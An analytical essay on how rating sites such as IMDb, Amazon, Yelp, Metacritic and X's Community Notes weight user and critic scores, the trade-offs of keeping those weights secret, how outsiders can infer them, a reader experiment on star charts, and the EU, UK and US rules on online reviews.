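IMDb users rate films from 1 to 10, and each film's main page shows a weighted average. In 2023, thousands of people gave Disney's remake of *The Little Mermaid* one star in a "review bombing", a campaign to lower a film's score. Fortune (2023) quotes IMDb's notice that "an alternate weighting calculation has been applied", and reports that IMDb kept the calculation secret so that nobody could get around it.

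IMDb publishes the unweighted mean, but on a separate page. A user called ClownFartTaco (2024) missed it and wrote a long complaint, *How can I view the "raw" unweighted average-rating for a show*, accusing the site of hiding it. An IMDb employee replied that it had been on the ratings page, under the chart of votes, since the early 1990s.

Amazon used an unweighted average until 2015, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. It now tells shoppers that it uses "advanced models to calculate star ratings, not just a simple average". Newer reviews and reviews from people who bought the product on Amazon count for more. According to a help text that users quote in Amazon Seller Forums' *Unfair Rating System*, ratings from anyone else don't count until they add something such as text or a picture.

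Amazon doesn't disclose how much more a new or verified review counts, how fast old reviews lose weight, or what other factors its models use. In 2015 it also planned to favor reviews that other customers found helpful, but its current explanation leaves out helpfulness. One seller on the Amazon Seller Forums had heard that negative reviews marked as helpful count for more regardless of age, and has no easy way to find out whether that is, or ever was, true.

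Yelp's software chooses which reviews to recommend, and only those count toward a restaurant's stars, so every review has a weight of either one or zero. On a page archived in 2015, Yelp said the software used "dozens of different signals", including measures of quality, reliability and activity. In its 2020 Trust and Safety Report, Yelp said it used "hundreds". Yelp keeps secret how it combines them. But the 2015 page also listed the reviews Yelp had left out, so anyone could see which reviews had no weight, though not why.

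Metacritic combines professional critics' reviews into a Metascore from 0 to 100. It gives some publications more weight because their reviews are more detailed and insightful, and because some have "more prestige and respect in their industry". The first reason might relate to reliability, while the second is reputation. Metacritic refuses to disclose how it weights each critic and gives no reason in *Can you tell me how each of the different critics are weighted* (2023).

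Community Notes is far more open. X publishes the scoring code and, every day, the notes, the ratings and data about contributors. Truong and colleagues, and Laprevotte, could run their tests because all of this is public. X develops the code internally and then exports it, so outsiders can't see whether the public version is the one in use, but they can test this by running it on the public ratings and comparing the results with the notes shown on the site.

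Meta has a similar program, but its explanation, updated in September 2026, includes neither code nor ratings. The company says it is still "working on how we can best share this information".

### Why publish, and why not

Outsiders can only find mistakes in what a site publishes. Metacritic publishes the table it uses to convert other scales, and *On the Validity of Metacritic in Assessing Game Value* (Greenwood-Ericksen, Poorman and Papp) points out a problem in it. Metacritic counts a B− as 67, but a critic who gives that grade probably has a little over 80% in mind, as in American schools. Metacritic keeps its weights secret, so critics and game studios would have no direct way to see a mistake of the same size in them.

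Money can depend on such mistakes. Greenwood-Ericksen and colleagues describe a report that the studio Obsidian missed a bonus because its game *Fallout: New Vegas* scored 84 instead of 85. Suppose half of a game's reviews give it 90 and the other half 70, for a simple average of 80. If the outlets that gave it 90 have one and a half times the weight of the others, the score is 82. Even modest weights can therefore decide whether a studio gets a bonus, and the studio can't check them.

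A weight can also be unfair to a rater, who can't contest it without knowing what it is. Hidden weights also make a sudden change in a score hard to interpret. IMDb user filmcritic reported that a film fell from 6.9 to 5.4 when its 116th vote came in, while the unweighted mean was 6.4. With equal weights, one vote could have lowered the score by at most 0.05. To cause the whole drop, the new vote would have needed about 39 times the average weight of the earlier ones, so IMDb more likely reweighted many old votes.

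IMDb's staff replied that the system "already detects and defeats attempts to stuff the ballot", and offered as proof that the weighted and unweighted averages differ for most titles. The difference proves only that the weights change the averages, which they would do even if they were wrong.

The main argument for keeping the weights secret is that attackers would use them. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unravelling the magic and alchemy of Metacritic* mentions the risk that, if Metacritic published its weights, fans could pester the most influential outlets for good reviews. On a review site, a list of weights would show which accounts are worth buying, and the formula would show how to make a new account look reliable. Greenwood-Ericksen and colleagues mention two more reasons, which a company may care about although they are unrelated to accuracy: the weights are a kind of intellectual property,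 and publishing them would amount to publicly ranking the publications.

Secrecy protects a score most when the weights are based on signals that are easy to fake. If a site gives extra weight to accounts with many followers, anyone who knows this can buy followers. If it instead bases the weights on check questions whose answers nobody knows yet, an attacker who knows the whole formula still has to get the answers right. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter caps the damage attackers can do, even if they know exactly how it works.

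Selvam and colleagues' analysis of X's Community Notes data led to new protections, but an attacker could do the same analysis with the public files.

### What outsiders can work out anyway

Keeping the weights secret only helps if attackers can't infer them from the scores, and sometimes they can with little more than arithmetic. Of more than 33,000 IMDb ratings of *The Little Mermaid*, Fortune counted around 13,000 with one star. The journalist Gavia Baker-Whitelaw reported an unweighted score of 4.7 and a weighted score of 7.0. For all the ratings to average 4.7, the other 20,000 must have averaged about 7.1. IMDb's calculation therefore gave nearly the same result as throwing out every one-star rating. IMDb may actually use a different method, such as discounting new accounts, but review bombers could see that their votes had almost no effect. Some of the 13,000 had probably watched the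 film and hated it, and nobody outside IMDb can tell whether their votes counted.

An attacker can also work out secret weights by posting a review and seeing how the score changes. Suppose a product has five 5-star reviews with equal weights, and the site shows scores to one decimal place. A new 1-star review lowers the score to 4.3 if it has the same weight as the others, and to 4.6 if it has half the weight. With a thousand 5-star reviews, the score stays at 5.0 in both cases. Secret weights are therefore easiest to discover on products with few reviews, where a fake review also changes the score most. On Yelp's 2015 pages, an attacker could see which fakes had failed just by checking the list of rejected reviews.

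For Metacritic's game scores, each game provides an equation. If $s_i$ is the score from outlet $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $M$ the Metascore, then

$$\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - M) = 0$$

The outlets' scores and the Metascore are public, so only the weights are unknown. Suppose a game has two reviews, 90 and 70, and a Metascore of 82. Metascores are whole numbers, so the true average is between 81.5 and 82.5, and the first outlet has between 1.35 and 1.67 times the weight of the second. Real games have more reviews, but someone with data from enough games could estimate the weights of all the regular outlets. Films are harder because the curve adds another unknown.

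In 2013, Greenwood-Ericksen presented an attempt to work out Metacritic's weights for game reviews, which sorted outlets into six classes. The news site Gamasutra announced that the research had revealed the weights. Kotaku was surprised that the top class included a volunteer fan site, while the well-known Eurogamer was only in the middle.

Metacritic called the results "wildly, wholly inaccurate". It said that it used far fewer classes, that the study had put outlets in the wrong ones, and that the top outlets had nowhere near six times the weight of the bottom ones. Kotaku then tried the model on the game *Swords & Soldiers* and got a score 7 to 8 points off. Greenwood-Ericksen admitted that the team had used wrong data to set two of its 189 weights.

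The model had reproduced about 50 Metascores, but that is weak evidence that its weights were right if the team also used those games to set them, because 189 adjustable numbers can fit 50 scores in many ways. The formula, as Kotaku describes it, also looks wrong. It multiplies each score by the outlet's weight, then divides the total by the number of scores instead of by the total weight. A game that got only 80s, all from outlets with a weight of 1.5, would score 120.

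Greenwood-Ericksen told Full Sail University, his employer, that people should take the model "with a grain of salt", according to Full Sail's *Game Design Grad and Staff Collaborate on Metacritic Study*. He was pleased with Metacritic's denial, which contained more about the weights than the company had ever disclosed. The secrecy held to the extent that a team that spent months on the problem got at least some weights wrong. It also allowed a wrong list to circulate among developers whose pay could depend on the scores. Metacritic could deny the list but could not prove it wrong without publishing the right one. A more careful team could still try to work out the equation, although Metacritic adjusts its weights from time to time, which makes older scores less useful.

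### What readers take a score to mean

Publishing the weights helps only if readers can make sense of them, and readers may not use even a simple average as intended. In an experiment reported in *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* (van Straaten, Mir Djawadi and colleagues, 2026), 107 students at Paderborn University in Germany ranked products by their ratings alone in December 2018. For each of 12 kinds of product, such as USB sticks, they saw three bar charts showing the share of customers who had given each number of stars. The students had a reason to rank honestly because they had a 70% chance of taking home their first choice and a 30% chance of taking home their second.

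Different ways of reading the charts lead to different rankings. Suppose these are two USB sticks:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick A | 20% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 60% | 3.90 |
| Stick B | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 3.85 |

Stick A has the higher mean rating. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a dud would choose stick B, which has no 1-star ratings. Someone who subtracts the percentage of bad ratings (1 or 2 stars) from the percentage of good ones (4 or 5) would also choose B, because the result is 50% for A and 65% for B.

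The mean predicted the students' choices better than the other simple rules. About 44.5% of the rankings matched it exactly, compared with 16.7% expected from random ranking. Of the 99 students whose choices fitted one rule best, 51 followed the mean. Another 17 subtracted bad ratings from good ones, 14 looked for the fewest 1- and 2-star ratings, and 12 looked for the fewest 1-star ratings. Nobody followed the median, although it is harder to manipulate. These groups are rough because each student gave only 12 rankings.

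The study also estimated that, on average, the step from 4 to 5 stars mattered about a third as much to the students as the step from 3 to 4, whereas the mean treats all steps as equal.

Half of the students also saw the exact percentages and the mean, but this made almost no difference. They followed the mean in 44.3% of rankings, compared with 44.7% for those who saw only the charts. The students' descriptions of their strategies hardly predicted what they did, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how they read reviews, including the one by Dai and colleagues.

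This is one experiment with students, and none of them saw a score that weighted some raters more than others, so it can't show whether people would understand such weights. It does suggest that many readers would mistake an unexplained weighted score for a plain mean, since the mean is the rule most of them come closest to using. Van Straaten and colleagues propose that shops let customers choose how to combine the stars. A shop could do this and still give some raters more weight, because how to combine the stars is a separate choice from how much each rater counts.

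### What the law requires

None of the main laws on online reviews requires a site to publish its raters' weights.

The EU amended its *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* to ban certain practices with reviews and add transparency duties. The changes have been in force since May 28, 2022, and the European Commission summarized them in a 2024 report. Businesses that show consumer reviews must disclose whether and how they make sure that the reviewers really used or bought the product. If customers can search for offers from different sellers, the site must also disclose the main parameters behind the ranking and their relative importance. These duties don't include disclosing the formula for a star rating. However, under the reform's preamble, businesses should also explain how they process reviews, and a consumer group could argue that this includes weighting. BEUC, the European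 consumer organization, complains in *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025) that EU law covers misleading reviews only partly and that enforcement is inconsistent.

Since February 17, 2024, Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms, except small ones, to state in plain language "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives user ratings as an example of such a parameter and notes that platforms don't have to disclose every one. A shop that lists its best-rated products first would therefore have to disclose that ratings affect the order, but probably not how it calculates them. The largest platforms, including Amazon, also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data.

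The UK's ban on fake reviews, part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, took effect on April 6, 2025. The competition regulator (the CMA), in its *Short guide for businesses*, counts an overall rating based on fake reviews as false or misleading information. The law firm Taylor Wessing says it is also bad practice to leave a star rating unchanged after removing fake reviews, or to give reviews that someone was rewarded for writing "comparable weight" to ordinary ones. A simple average that mixes rewarded and ordinary reviews can therefore be a legal risk in the UK. In May 2026 the CMA wrote to several sites that recommend tradespeople, raising concerns about the sites' practices.

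In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. It bans fake reviews, paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, and reviews by a company's managers that don't disclose their role. A business also may not hide negative reviews of what it sells while implying that it shows all or most reviews. The rule doesn't cover how a site weights the reviews it shows.

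### Between full secrecy and full publication

A site can disclose part of what it does. These options differ mainly in who learns what, and when:

| Option | Accuracy | Openness | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the weighted and unweighted scores together | No loss | Everyone sees how much the weights matter, but not why | Attackers can see whether their votes counted |
| Publish a few weight classes | Small loss | Raters can contest their class | Attackers know which accounts are worth most |
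| Publish the method, but not individual weights | No loss | Outsiders can judge the method, but not whether the site follows it | Good if the signals are hard to fake |
| Publish the data after a delay | No loss | Complete, but late | Good against short campaigns, weaker against old accounts |
| Have an outsider audit the weights | No loss, and the auditor may find errors | The public has to trust the auditor | Very good, since attackers learn almost nothing |

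Sorting raters into weight classes loses fairly little accuracy. Suppose a site has classes that count 1, 2, 4 and 8 times, and puts each rater in the class closest in proportion to their ideal weight. Nobody's weight is off by more than a factor of about 1.4. If the raters' errors are independent, this raises the variance of the score by at most 12.5%, and usually by less. On Yelp, where an elite review was worth about 1.2 ordinary ones, all the reviewers would end up in the same class, with almost no loss of accuracy.

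Showing both scores is the easiest option, because IMDb already has both numbers. Readers who saw 7.0 and 4.7 side by side would have known that IMDb had adjusted the score, though not how. But the review bombers would also have got their 4.7 onto the main page.

Delaying publication of the votes and weights works best when the score matters only for a short time. Most people decide within weeks of a film's release whether to see it, so publishing them a year later would let researchers look for favoritism without helping anyone attack that film's score. The data would still reveal which long-standing accounts have a high weight, unless the site replaced the account names with random codes. For Community Notes, a delay would slow down the researchers who have been finding its weaknesses.

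An auditor can test things that the public can't, such as whether Yelp leaves out fewer bad reviews of restaurants that advertise on it. But the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act check whether a platform complies with that law, so a platform could pass with inaccurate star ratings. A useful audit of the weights would have to compare the scores with something outside the site, such as check questions.

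A panel of ten experts has less reason for secrecy than a rating website. Strangers can't join the panel with a hundred fake accounts, and if the weights come from check questions, members can see their own results and object to a bad question. Members may reasonably want to keep private who got a weight of zero. The organizer can publish every answer and weight under code names, so that outsiders can recompute the combined result without learning who those members were.
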